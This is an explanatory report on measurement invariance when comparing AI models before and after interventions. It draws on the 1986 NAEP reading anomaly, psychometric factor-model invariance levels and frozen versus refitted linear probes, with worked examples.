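# Keeping the measuring instrument fixed when comparing a model across interventions

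## What is the measuring instrument, and why does it matter whether it changes?

Researchers often measure some property of an AI model, change the model, measure again, and treat the difference between the two scores as the effect of the change. The property might be honesty, programming skill, or whether the model internally distinguishes true sentences from false ones. Researchers can't observe such properties directly, so they rely on a measuring procedure, which consists of software, data and often a second AI model. If any of these changes between the two measurements, the scores may differ even if the property has not changed.

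In this report, the *instrument* is everything that turns a model's activations or outputs into a score, including the settings and the scoring code. The *construct* is the property the score should reflect. A *condition* is one of the model states being compared, and an *intervention* is the change from one condition to another.

### Models, interventions and instruments

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand. These numbers are the model's activations. Activations depend on the text and on the model's weights, the far larger set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs.

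Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, so a researcher can compare an early checkpoint with a late one to see what the model learned in between. An ablation disables or removes part of a model to find out what that part contributes. The part can be a single unit or a direction in activation space. If *h* is the list of activations and *d* is a direction of length one, the ablated activations are *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*, which have no component along *d*. A new prompt doesn't change the weights, but it does change the activations and outputs, so it also creates a new condition.

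A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. To build one for truth, a researcher collects true and false sentences, runs each through the model, records the activations *h*, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for true sentences and low for false ones. Researchers usually test the probe on sentences not used in the fitting, and often summarize the result with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three true sentences score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0. Of the nine pairs of a true and a false sentence, eight are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

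A probe also depends on choices that the formula leaves out. One is the training examples. A probe fitted on sentences about cities may find a different direction from one fitted on arithmetic, even though both would be called truth probes. The layer and token position matter too. For example, the last token may be a full stop under one prompt format and a line break under another. Many researchers also standardise the activations first, subtracting the average of each and dividing by its spread. If the code recomputes those averages in each condition, the scores no longer show a uniform shift that the intervention caused in the activations, even though the weights *w* are unchanged. The threshold above which a score counts as "true" matters as well. With a threshold of zero, the probe in the example gets five of the six sentences right. If a fine-tune lowered every score by 3, the AUROC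 would still be 0.89 because the order is the same, but the probe would label all six sentences false and get only three right.

When there is no exact answer to check against, researchers often score a model's outputs with a grader, also called a judge, which is another language model together with its prompt and settings. The company that supplies the grader may replace the underlying model without changing the product name. The grader's prompt contains the scale and the instructions, so even small edits to it change the instrument. The temperature sets how randomly the model picks each token, and above zero the same answer can get different grades on different runs. The output parser, the few lines of code that extract a grade from the grader's text, is probably the least visible part. A parser that takes the first digit it finds turns a 10 into a 1, and one that discards malformed replies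 changes which answers count towards the average.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The tasks can change, such as when maintainers fix a faulty question. If the tasks take many steps, the benchmark also includes agent software, which gives the model its tools, runs its commands and stops it at some limit. Raising that limit from 50 steps to 100 makes it a different test. The scoring code can also change, for instance to accept 1/2 where the answer key has 0.5. The benchmark's name in the results table stays the same after any of these changes.

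### One difference and two unknowns

A score depends on both the model and the measuring instrument. Suppose a truth probe reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on a base model, and a newly trained probe reaches 0.80 on a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning may have weakened whatever the first probe picked up, or the new probe may have had poorer training sentences and would have reached only 0.80 on the base model too. The two effects can also run in opposite directions. For example, fine-tuning could raise the score by 0.05 while the new probe lowers it by 0.15. The 0.10 difference between the scores isn't enough to separate these effects. That takes at least a third score, from either the original probe on the fine-tuned model or the new probe on the base model.

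Testing specialists faced this problem long before anyone trained a probe on a language model, and they still cite the case of a 1986 national reading test.

### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a survey, mandated by the US Congress, of what American pupils know and how that changes over time. In the 1980s it tested about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17, and the Educational Testing Service ran it under contract to the Education Department. When the staff compared the 1986 reading results with those of 1984, the averages for 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped steeply, while the results for 13-year-olds looked normal. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, did not believe the drops were real. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes him as saying that if they were, "the whole world would have recognized that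 we have a reading problem". His staff asked test publishers and state officials whether other tests had shown a similar fall. The other tests had not, and NAEP held back its report.

The staff looked for a cause in the sampling, the statistics, the types of question, and even the date, since the space shuttle Challenger exploded while the assessment was under way. Their technical report, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), ruled out errors of sampling, scaling and quality control beyond reasonable doubt. That left the changes NAEP had made to the assessment itself, whose effects could not be estimated from the existing data.

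The changes looked minor. The comparison rested on questions that NAEP had already used in 1984, but in 1986 they appeared in a different order and among different material. Some 1984 booklets had combined reading with writing, which was not a subject in 1986, so the material around at least some reading questions changed. An Education Department panel of 15 experts, led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University, also found that pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier and had to answer more background questions about themselves, as *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports.

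A question's position in a booklet can affect whether a child can answer it. Ong (2019), in *Are All Cognitive Items Equally Prone to Position Effects?*, gave the questions of two low-stakes tests in different orders to groups of university students. Questions became harder when they came later, especially long questions and easy ones. Ong's students were adults taking different tests three decades later, so the size of the effect does not carry over to 1986, but the mechanism is real. Because the effect varies from question to question, adding the same amount to every score would not correct for it.

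The panel found that the gap between strong and weak readers was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, and the majority thought the changes might have hurt poorer students most. They also thought the 1984 result for 17-year-olds might have been unusually high, because school reforms in 1983 might have pushed more pupils to drop out, raising the average of those who stayed. In that case, part of the apparent drop came from a change in who took the test.

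One member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, dissented. She argued that the declines were real and caused by changes in teaching, including a shift away from phonics (teaching children to connect letters with sounds), which she thought had harmed weaker 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast. Chall's position deserves more weight than it gets when the declines are called an "anomaly". Lapointe distrusted the data mainly because they were surprising, and an assessment cannot deliver bad news if its staff explain away each surprise. Haertel himself complained that an assessment people trust so little is not doing much good.

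More data could help show how much of a change in scores comes from the test. In 1988 NAEP gave the 1984 test to one sample of pupils and the 1986 test to another. If the samples are alike, a gap between their averages must come from the tests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the average appeared to fall 8 points, from 290 in 1984 to 282 in 1986. If pupils in 1988 average 290 on the 1984 version and 284 on the 1986 version, the 1986 version lowers the average by 6 points. Adding those 6 points to the 1986 average gives 288, which reduces the fall to 2 points.

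This correction assumes that the new version lowered scores by as much in 1986 as it did in 1988. Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, describes a stronger design that gives both versions at both dates, which shows whether the effect of the new version has changed. NAEP could not retest the pupils of 1986, but AI researchers can retest an old model if they have kept its checkpoint and the old instrument.

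Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they found that the true decline between 1984 and 1986 was slight at all three ages, and that pupils were back at their 1984 level by 1988. The large drops probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The original figures had shown a slight improvement for 13-year-olds, so the altered test seems to have inflated the scores of the one group whose results nobody found suspicious.

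Giving two whole versions side by side measures the total effect of everything that differs between them, but does not by itself separate the effects of question order, neighbouring material and the other differences. According to the report, the results "are not fully understood", and NAEP again left 1986 out of its published trend. Two years later, in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, Zwick (1992) still wrote that the drop resulted "in part" from order and context. The recovery within two years fits badly with Chall's explanation that teaching methods caused a steep decline. She may have been closer to right about younger children over a longer period, because in the trend report that Education Week (1990) covered, 9-year-olds' scores fell in the early 1980s and stayed low through 1988.

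The 1990 analysis contained a sentence that is still remembered, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-range trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

### When the instrument stays the same and the world does not

NAEP followed the advice almost literally by splitting into two assessments, as Kolen recounts in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. The main assessment could change along with teaching, while a separate long-term assessment kept the same booklets and procedures from one round to the next. Their results sometimes differed. For example, the main assessment showed greater relative gains in high-school writing than the long-term one.

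Keeping the booklets fixed did not fully protect the trend either. Kolen repeats an example from Zwick, a science question on acid rain that NAEP used in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier over those years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had learned more science. Although its wording stayed the same, it had come to measure, at least partly, exposure to the news. Other questions can become harder as their content dates. Ho treats this as a central paradox of the work, because changing the measure weakens the basis for measuring progress, while keeping it weakens the basis for measuring what pupils are learning now.

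By 2004 many of the long-term questions were more than thirty years old, and NAEP replaced reading passages on outdated issues, along with much else. This time it gave the old and new assessments to randomly assigned groups in the same year. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* reports average reading scores within 3 points of each other at every age. The statisticians had first set the two averages equal for all pupils who took the test without special accommodations, which makes the close averages weaker evidence that the versions are comparable. Results for boys and girls, racial groups and regions were also nearly the same on both versions, and this is stronger evidence because nothing in the method forced them to match.

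AI instruments can become outdated without changing, like the acid-rain question. If a coding benchmark's questions and answers end up in a later model's training data, the model's score reflects memory as well as skill, even though the benchmark's files are the same. A probe can become outdated in a less obvious way. Its weights *w* pick out the direction that separated true from false sentences in the base model, and fine-tuning may move that separation to another direction. The old probe then gives the fine-tuned model a worse score, even though the model still distinguishes true from false as well as before.

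## When do psychologists accept that two groups were measured on the same scale?

A psychologist who gives the same questionnaire to two groups has much the same problem as a researcher who applies an old probe to a fine-tuned model. The questions are identical, but one group may understand a question or use the answer scale differently from the other. Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, has a definition of when two groups' scores are comparable and a sequence of tests for checking whether they meet it.

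### Meredith's definition

William Meredith, a psychologist at Berkeley, took up the question in his presidential address to the Psychometric Society. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, uses a definition that he credits to Mellenbergh. Scores are measurement invariant with respect to some grouping if

F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*)

for every score *x*, every level *w* of the construct and every group *v*. F is the distribution of the scores, and the vertical bar means "given". So if a psychologist already knows how much of the construct a person has, learning the person's group adds nothing to the prediction of their score.

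The groups may differ in the construct by any amount. Suppose native and non-native speakers take an arithmetic test, and the non-native speakers are worse at arithmetic on average. Their lower scores don't violate the definition. A wordy question would violate it if a non-native speaker were less likely to answer correctly than a native speaker who is equally good at arithmetic.

A test is invariant only with respect to a particular grouping. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not when they are also divided by age. The definition also covers the whole distribution of scores, including its spread, which is more than most researchers check. Nobody can check invariance directly, because *w* is what the test is meant to measure, so psychologists need a model of how the construct produces the scores.

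### Four levels of invariance

The usual choice is the factor model, which in each group has the form

*x* = τ + Λη + ε.

Here *x* is the list of a person's item scores and η is the person's level of the construct, or of several constructs. For a single item, the intercept τ is the expected score of someone whose construct level is zero. The loading λ, one entry of Λ, is how much the score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The residual ε is everything else that affects the answer, such as a lapse of attention or something peculiar to that question. If a group's average on the construct is κ, its average score on the item is τ + λκ. Two groups' average scores can therefore differ because of κ, which the psychologist wants to compare, or because of τ or λ.

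Configural invariance requires only that the same items reflect the same constructs in both groups. It would fail if the item "my heart often races" in an anxiety questionnaire reflected anxiety among office workers but training habits among athletes. When configural invariance holds, a psychologist may say that the answers are organised in the same way in both groups, but can't yet compare the amounts of a construct between them.

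With metric invariance the loadings are equal too, so a one-unit rise in anxiety changes each item's score by the same amount in both groups. The psychologist can then compare how much anxiety varies within each group, or how steeply exam marks fall as anxiety rises, but cannot compare average levels because the zero points may differ. Similarly, a rise of ten degrees Celsius equals a rise of ten kelvin, but 20 °C and 20 K are different temperatures.

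Scalar invariance also requires each item's intercept to be equal across groups. Equally anxious people then have the same expected score on every item, whichever group they belong to, so a difference in average scores reflects a difference in average anxiety. Meredith calls this strong factorial invariance and stresses that testing it means modelling the items' averages as well as the correlations between them, because a shifted intercept doesn't change the correlations.

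Strict invariance also requires the residuals to have the same variance in both groups. Meredith argued that fairness depends on this whenever scores decide who gets a place. For example, an applicant whose true level is one point below the cut-off gets in 16% of the time if the residual standard deviation in their group is 1, but 31% of the time if it is 2.

These conditions failed in Meredith's own data, which came from twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men aged about 53. A model that allowed the sexes to differ only through three common abilities fitted badly (*p* = .002). He got a fully satisfactory fit only when he let some tests have their own sex differences in average and in residual variance. One of these was a test of general information, on which he thought the men did better almost surely because they had more education. He concluded that biased items generally probably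 arise this way, from some second property that the test's designers had no interest in.

### Why a separate fit in each group cannot compare averages

The construct has no natural zero or unit. If a psychologist adds 5 to everyone's η and lowers each intercept by five times its loading, the model predicts the same answers. Doubling every η and halving every loading also leaves the predictions unchanged. Before software can estimate the model, the psychologist has to choose a zero and a unit, and the common choice is to give the construct an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

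Setting the average to 0 is harmless within one group. If the psychologist does it separately in two groups, both averages are 0 whatever the data. Suppose four anxiety items on a seven-point scale each have an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1. If group B were truly two units more anxious than group A, a separate fit would still give B an average of 0, and B's intercepts would be 5 instead of 3.

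Psychologists solve this by fitting both groups together and assuming that one item, the anchor, has the same intercept and loading in both. The anchor gives the groups a common zero and unit. The difference between the groups on the construct is the difference between their average scores on the anchor, divided by its loading. Psychologists can then test the remaining items against the anchor.

But we still have to choose which item should be the anchor. Suppose groups A and B are equally anxious, and three of the four items work identically in both. Group B's translation of the fourth item uses a milder word, so people in that group agree with it more readily, and its intercept is 4.2 instead of 3.

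| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Group B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

A psychologist who averages the items finds group B more anxious by 0.3 points. If the construct and each residual have a variance of 1 and each group has 200 people, that gap is about 2.7 standard errors, enough for the psychologist to report a false finding with confidence. A larger sample would increase that confidence without correcting the error.

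With item 1 as the anchor, the estimated difference in anxiety is zero and item 4 appears to be shifted by 1.2. With item 4 as the anchor, group B is 1.2 units more anxious, and items 1, 2 and 3 all appear to have intercepts 1.2 too low. The two accounts fit the data equally well. Most people would prefer the first because one shifted item is more plausible than three that happen to be shifted by the same amount, but this reasoning fails if one cause affects most of the items. To know that the anchor is invariant, the psychologist would have to test it against another anchor, whose invariance would also need testing.

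In the extreme case, everyone in group B chooses an answer 1.2 points higher on all four items, whatever the question. B then appears more anxious by 1.2 points whichever item is used as the anchor, and no test of invariance on these four items can detect the error.

Unequal intercepts distort this comparison more than unequal loadings do. If item 4 had a loading of 1.5 in group B and an unchanged intercept, its average would still be 3, because the extra 0.5 multiplies a construct average of zero. The unequal loading would matter only for groups whose construct average is far from zero. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* found the same pattern in simulations, where one or two unequal intercepts substantially distorted the difference between groups' total scores, while unequal loadings had only small effects.

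### Testing the levels on real data

The dominant method, multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, fits the factor model to both groups together several times, adding constraints each time. The first fit requires only that the groups have the same factor structure, the second adds equal loadings, and the third adds equal intercepts. Every constraint makes the fit at least slightly worse, so researchers must decide how much worsening to tolerate.

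In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the method to compare an English questionnaire with its new Chinese version. The questionnaire measures how empathic a technology seems. Six of its ten statements concern emotional responsiveness, and the other four concern understanding and trust. In each language, 200 people watched a video of one of four systems, then rated statements such as "The system understood my goals" on a slider from 0 to 100.

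| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 158.84 | 68 | .974 | .082 |
| Metric | 175.82 | 76 | .971 | .081 |
| Scalar | 208.64 | 84 | .964 | .086 |

χ² measures the mismatch between the data and the model, and the degrees of freedom count the independent ways in which the data could have contradicted it. The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, with 1 as a perfect fit. RMSEA is a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, and many researchers like to see it below .08. Making ten loadings equal adds only eight degrees of freedom, because for each of the two constructs one loading's worth of information goes into setting the common unit. The intercepts add eight for the same reason, since two go into setting the zeros.

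If the added constraints were true, χ² would rise by more than 15.51 in fewer than 5% of samples. It rose by 16.98 at the metric step and 32.82 at the scalar step, so a strict χ² test rejects both sets of constraints. Schmidmaier and colleagues relied on the other indexes. CFI fell by only .003 and then .007, and they concluded that researchers can meaningfully compare scores from the two versions.

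Their reading fits a common rule of thumb that tolerates a fall in CFI of up to .01. Cheung and Rensvold proposed the rule in *Evaluating Goodness-of-Fit Indexes for Testing Measurement Invariance* (2002), after examining twenty fit indexes in simulated two-group comparisons. They wanted an alternative to χ², which grows with sample size, so a large enough study rejects invariance over even a trivial difference between groups. Chen showed in simulations published in 2007 that the fall in CFI also depends on how many items differ and in what pattern, which makes any single cut-off doubtful. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that were not invariant and found that a much stricter limit of .002 performed well. The Chinese questionnaire fails that limit at both steps.

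So data from the same 400 people can pass or fail depending on the rule. A fall in CFI is also an odd basis for the decision, because it summarises misfit over all items and doesn't measure how far off the comparison of averages is. In the anxiety example, the useful number is the error of 0.3 points, which a reader can compare with the size of the effect being discussed.

Chinese and English participants rated the two empathic systems about equally, but Chinese participants rated the two non-empathic ones much higher, by up to 52 points in median emotional responsiveness. Schmidmaier and colleagues argue that a general fault in the translation would have shifted the ratings of all four systems. But they can't rule out a difference in response style, because earlier research found Chinese respondents less inclined to extreme rejection, and the two samples also came from different recruitment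 companies. If people avoid the bottom of the slider on every item, much of that habit can show up in the factor model as higher perceived empathy, as the uniform shift of 1.2 points did.

When scalar invariance fails, psychologists usually still compare the groups. In 1989, Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed partial invariance, which lets the items that cause the misfit differ between the groups and keeps the rest as anchors. Researchers often find the misfitting items with the modification index, which estimates how far χ² would fall if one constraint were dropped. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists this index alongside newer methods such as alignment, which chooses group averages and variances to minimize the overall differences in intercepts and loadings. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (1993), Reise, Widaman and Pugh faced a lack of full invariance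 in mood ratings from Minnesota and China, and treated partial invariance as one way to establish a common scale.

Partial invariance works well in the anxiety example. Once item 4 has its own intercept in group B, the estimated difference in anxiety is zero. But the raw averages are still 3.0 and 3.3, so the correction helps only people who report the model's estimate instead of the average score. It also depends on identifying the right item, which is circular in the same way as choosing an anchor.

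### When the treatment changes how people use the scale

The two "groups" can also be the same people at different times. Wu, Li and Zumbo note that their advice on invariance applies equally to groups that received different interventions and to the same respondents measured repeatedly. Repeated measurement is the closest case to comparing an AI model before and after fine-tuning. In that case, the treatment may change how people answer as well as the property it targets. Psychologists call this response shift.

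Suppose a manager rates her listening skills as 5 out of 7, attends a course on listening, and afterwards gives herself a 4. The course probably taught her what good listening involves, so she now judges herself by a higher standard, though she may have become worse at it. In 1976, Robert Golembiewski and colleagues, who studied programmes for changing organisations, distinguished three kinds of change. Alpha change is a real change along a scale that has stayed the same. In beta change, the person has recalibrated the scale, so that a 4 now means what a 6 used to mean. In gamma change, the person has redefined the property itself, as the manager would if she used to think of listening as keeping quiet and now thinks of it as asking questions.

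The levels of invariance roughly correspond to these three kinds of change. Gamma change tends to appear as a different structure or pattern of loadings before and after, and beta change as different loadings or intercepts. If none of these has changed, a difference in the construct's average counts as alpha change. But if a person recalibrates every item equally, the result looks exactly like alpha change. One remedy is to ask the manager after the course to rate how well she used to listen. If she now gives her earlier self a 2, both ratings use the same standard and she has improved by two points. However, the comparison then depends on her memory and on her wish to believe that the course was worth attending.

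### How strict should the requirement be?

In international surveys, invariance fails so often that some researchers doubt whether the failures matter. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that a main cause is the fixed ends of the scale, which leave a group little room to vary when its average is near one end. For a yes/no item, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who agree, so it is 0.25 in a country where half agree and about 0.05 where 95% do. With so little variance, the items can't correlate in the usual way, and the loadings differ even if everyone understood the questions identically. Non-invariance therefore doesn't prove that cultures understand the questions differently.

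Welzel and colleagues also hold that non-invariance has no practical consequence for how a construct relates to other variables. Christian Welzel had given priority to these relationships years earlier, in a reply published in Rudnev (2016), *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. He complained that scholars who look only at the coherence among the items throw out constructs that are strongly linked to everything theory predicts.

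Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, dispute each step. In the factor model, the construct causes the answers, as an infection causes both a fever and a cough. Welzel's side treats the items as making up the construct, as prices make up a price index, and Meuleman's side finds no adequate theoretical argument for that. They add that factor models for ordered categories exist and can deal with averages near the end of a scale. They also object that links to outside variables can't replace a test of comparability, because comparing those links across countries presupposes comparable scores. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, grant Welzel's side a point about the narrow use of single tools but reject its conclusion. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against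 the Mainstream*, stand by their position and offer a mathematical proof that non-invariance is an artefact of differing averages on closed scales.

Meuleman's side has the better case when the comparison is between averages. Adding 1.2 to item 4 for everyone in group B doesn't change the correlation within that group between the total score and any outside variable. A scale can therefore correlate strongly with outside variables in both groups and still show a false difference between the groups' averages. Correlations across many countries can also hold despite such errors, if the errors are small compared with the real differences. Welzel's arithmetic is still a good reason not to infer from a failed test that two groups understood the questions differently.

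Other researchers think the usual standard is too lax. Wu and colleagues regard strict invariance as necessary for comparing constructs at all. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that the usual rule of requiring scalar invariance to compare averages holds for continuous items but only partly for items with a few ordered answers or a right and a wrong one. Comparing observed averages on those items requires full strict invariance. A right-or-wrong item works like the cut-off in the admissions example, so more noise can raise the success rate of people below it from 16% to 31% without any gain in ability. The same problem applies to most benchmarks, because they score each task as passed or failed.

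A further result concerns individuals. Sočan, in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, asks whether two people from different groups with the same total score also have the same expected level of the construct. Scalar invariance doesn't guarantee it. Meredith's definition runs from the construct to the score, while a psychologist with a test result in hand has to reason the other way. Part of any extreme score is luck, so the best estimate of a person's true level lies somewhere between what the score suggests and the average of the person's group. For two people with the same score, the expected levels differ by

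κ(1 − ω₂) + (ω₂ − ω₁)C.

Here κ is the second group's average on the construct when the first group's average is zero. The reliability coefficient ω is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the construct, and C is the total score converted to the construct's scale. The difference is zero at every score only if the two groups have equal averages and equal reliability.

In practice the effect is often small. Sočan reanalysed a ten-item resilience questionnaire on which more educated people averaged 0.342 standard deviations higher than less educated people, with reliabilities of .788 and .840. Where C is zero, a more educated person's expected resilience is about 0.07 standard deviations higher than that of a less educated person with the same score (0.342 × (1 − .788)). The gap exceeded 0.2, which he tentatively treats as the limit of negligible bias, only for totals of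 12 or lower out of 40.

### From people to models

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply Meredith's definition to language models. They mainly ask whether a personality test measures the same thing in a model as in a person, but they also warn against assuming invariance between two models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average score, but it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had risen. In the factor model, fine-tuning has shifted the intercepts of the law questions.

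Applying the definition to comparisons across interventions requires choosing counterparts for the person, the item and the group. The following choices are an analogy, and others are possible.

| Instrument | Person | Item | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A sentence, as the model's activations represent it | One of several probes for the same property | The model before or after the intervention |
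| Grader | One output | One criterion in the grader's instructions, or one of several graders | The condition that produced the output |
| Benchmark | A model | A task | Models with or without the intervention |

Several of these ideas also apply to comparing a model across interventions. In the earlier example, the fine-tune that lowered every probe score by 3 caused a shift in intercept. Fitting a new probe in each condition resembles fitting the factor model separately in each group, because each fit sets its own zero and unit. Response shift also has a parallel, since fine-tuning may change both the property and how it appears in the activations or outputs.

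In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models benchmark scenarios with two acceptable choices and scored how often each model chose the option associated with a particular cultural value. They also tested eleven of the models on a Russian translation and at a second temperature. The models kept roughly the same rank order across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, but absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Intercept shifts that affect all models alike would produce this pattern. These results support ranking the models within one condition, but comparing one model's English score with another's Russian score would be a mistake.

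Meredith's definition can be easier to check for probes than for psychological tests, because a researcher often knows which sentences are true, whereas a psychologist never knows a respondent's true anxiety. If the construct is the truth of the sentence, the researcher can check the definition almost directly by comparing the distribution of probe scores for true sentences before and after the intervention. But the truth label is only a proxy if the construct is whether the model internally represents the sentence as true. An intervention could change what the model represents without changing the label, and a researcher using this check would then mistake a real effect for a fault in the probe.

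The analogy is weaker statistically. The factor model assumes that answers to different items are unrelated once the construct is accounted for, but probes trained on the same activations share errors, and so do graders built on the same language model. There is also no settled population of models to sample from. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which descend from a few pre-trained ones. They leave open whether a model is more like one person or a whole population.

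The difficulty is greatest for the most common benchmark comparison, between one base model and one fine-tuned version of it, because each group has only one member. Estimating a loading requires members that differ in the construct, and a hundred runs of the same model differ only in the randomness of sampling. A researcher can't fit the factor model without adding other models to each group, for instance by applying the same fine-tuning to several base models.

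## What does a frozen probe measure, and what does a refitted one measure?

A probe scores each sentence separately, so a researcher can compare even one base model with one fine-tuned version of it in some detail. But the result depends on which probe is used after the intervention. A researcher can freeze the probe by fitting it once in a reference condition, usually the base model, and applying it unchanged in every other condition, or refit it by training a new probe in each condition.

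Let F(*c*) be the score in condition *c* of the probe fitted in the reference condition, and let R(*c*) be the score in *c* of a probe fitted in *c*. The score can be AUROC, accuracy or another summary, as long as it is the same for both probes and is computed on sentences that neither probe trained on. F and R are equal in the reference condition, where the two probes are the same, but they can differ in any other condition.

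### Refitting estimates decodability

R(*c*) estimates how well the best probe of a given kind can recover a property from the activations in condition *c*. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. Let V be a family of prediction rules, such as all linear probes. Each rule *f* takes the activations *h* and gives a probability for each possible label *y*. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that rules in the family can reach:

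H_V(*Y* | *h*) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log *f*[*h*](*y*)].

Here E is the average over sentences, and "inf" is the greatest lower bound, in practice the loss of the best rule. Usable information is the amount by which the activations reduce the loss, compared with guessing without them:

I_V(*h* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *h*).

If half the sentences are true and the logarithm has base 2, guessing without the activations gives an average loss of 1 bit per sentence. If the best linear probe lowers this to 0.4 bits, the activations contain 0.6 bits of linearly usable information about truth. Fitting a probe searches V for the best rule, so the probe's loss on held-out sentences estimates the V-entropy, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in *Conditional probing* (2021). AUROC and accuracy score the same predictions differently, so they track usable information only roughly.

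Usable information depends on the family V as well as the activations. If V contains every possible rule, usable information becomes Shannon's mutual information, which does not depend on how hard the decoding is. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, although nobody without the key can use it. Hewitt and colleagues similarly note that giving every sentence its own serial number preserves all the mutual information in a language model's representation of it. An intervention that scrambled the activations reversibly would leave mutual information unchanged but could still reduce every linear probe to chance.

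This can happen with only two activations per sentence. Suppose true sentences lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, but multiplying the two activations separates the classes perfectly. So "not decodable" always means not decodable by a particular kind of probe. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property.

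R(*c*) is also only an estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more complex families. A researcher who fits one probe on 2,000 sentences and the next on 200 may find a lower R the second time only because the smaller sample produced a worse probe.

### Freezing tests one decoder

F(*c*) measures how well one rule, chosen in the reference condition and then kept fixed, predicts the labels from the new activations. A low F(*c*) means that this rule has stopped working, but another rule in the same family may still work perfectly.

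Because F and R are equal in the reference condition, which we can call 0, the change in F splits exactly into two parts:

F(*c*) − F(0) = [R(*c*) − R(0)] + [F(*c*) − R(*c*)].

The first bracket is the change in decodability. The second is the gap between the frozen probe and a refitted one on the same activations.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, report both quantities for a language model trained on coding with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Their prompts pair several names with one-word tasks, add distracting text and then ask for the task paired with one of the names. A linear probe predicts the right task from the activations at the last token. There are 25 possible tasks, so random guessing would be right 4% of the time. The accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while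 that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The identity gives −0.150 = −0.072 − 0.078, so slightly less than half of the frozen probe's loss remains after refitting.

The fall in the refitted probe is the less certain of the two. In another analysis in the same paper, Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no trend in a refitted probe over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code.

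The two parts can also have opposite signs. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them to later models built from each. These were either distilled models, which a developer had fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning, or ordinary chat versions. Two of these comparisons appear below beside the coding result.

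| Comparison | F(0) = R(0) | F(*c*) | R(*c*) | Change in F | Change in R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravulapalli and Chadha: coding reward (accuracy) | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.792 | −0.150 | −0.072 | −0.078 |
| Tsatsos: Llama 8B, distilled (AUROC) | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | −0.011 | +0.022 | −0.033 |
| Tsatsos: Qwen Math 7B, chat version, new prompt set (AUROC) | 0.747 | 0.763 | 0.735 | +0.016 | −0.012 | +0.028 |

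In the distilled Llama model, harmfulness became slightly easier to decode while the old probe did slightly worse. The old probe's drop of 0.011 is within the margin of error, but new probes beat the base model's result in all eight pairs of models on this prompt set. An almost unchanged F can therefore result from two changes that nearly cancel.

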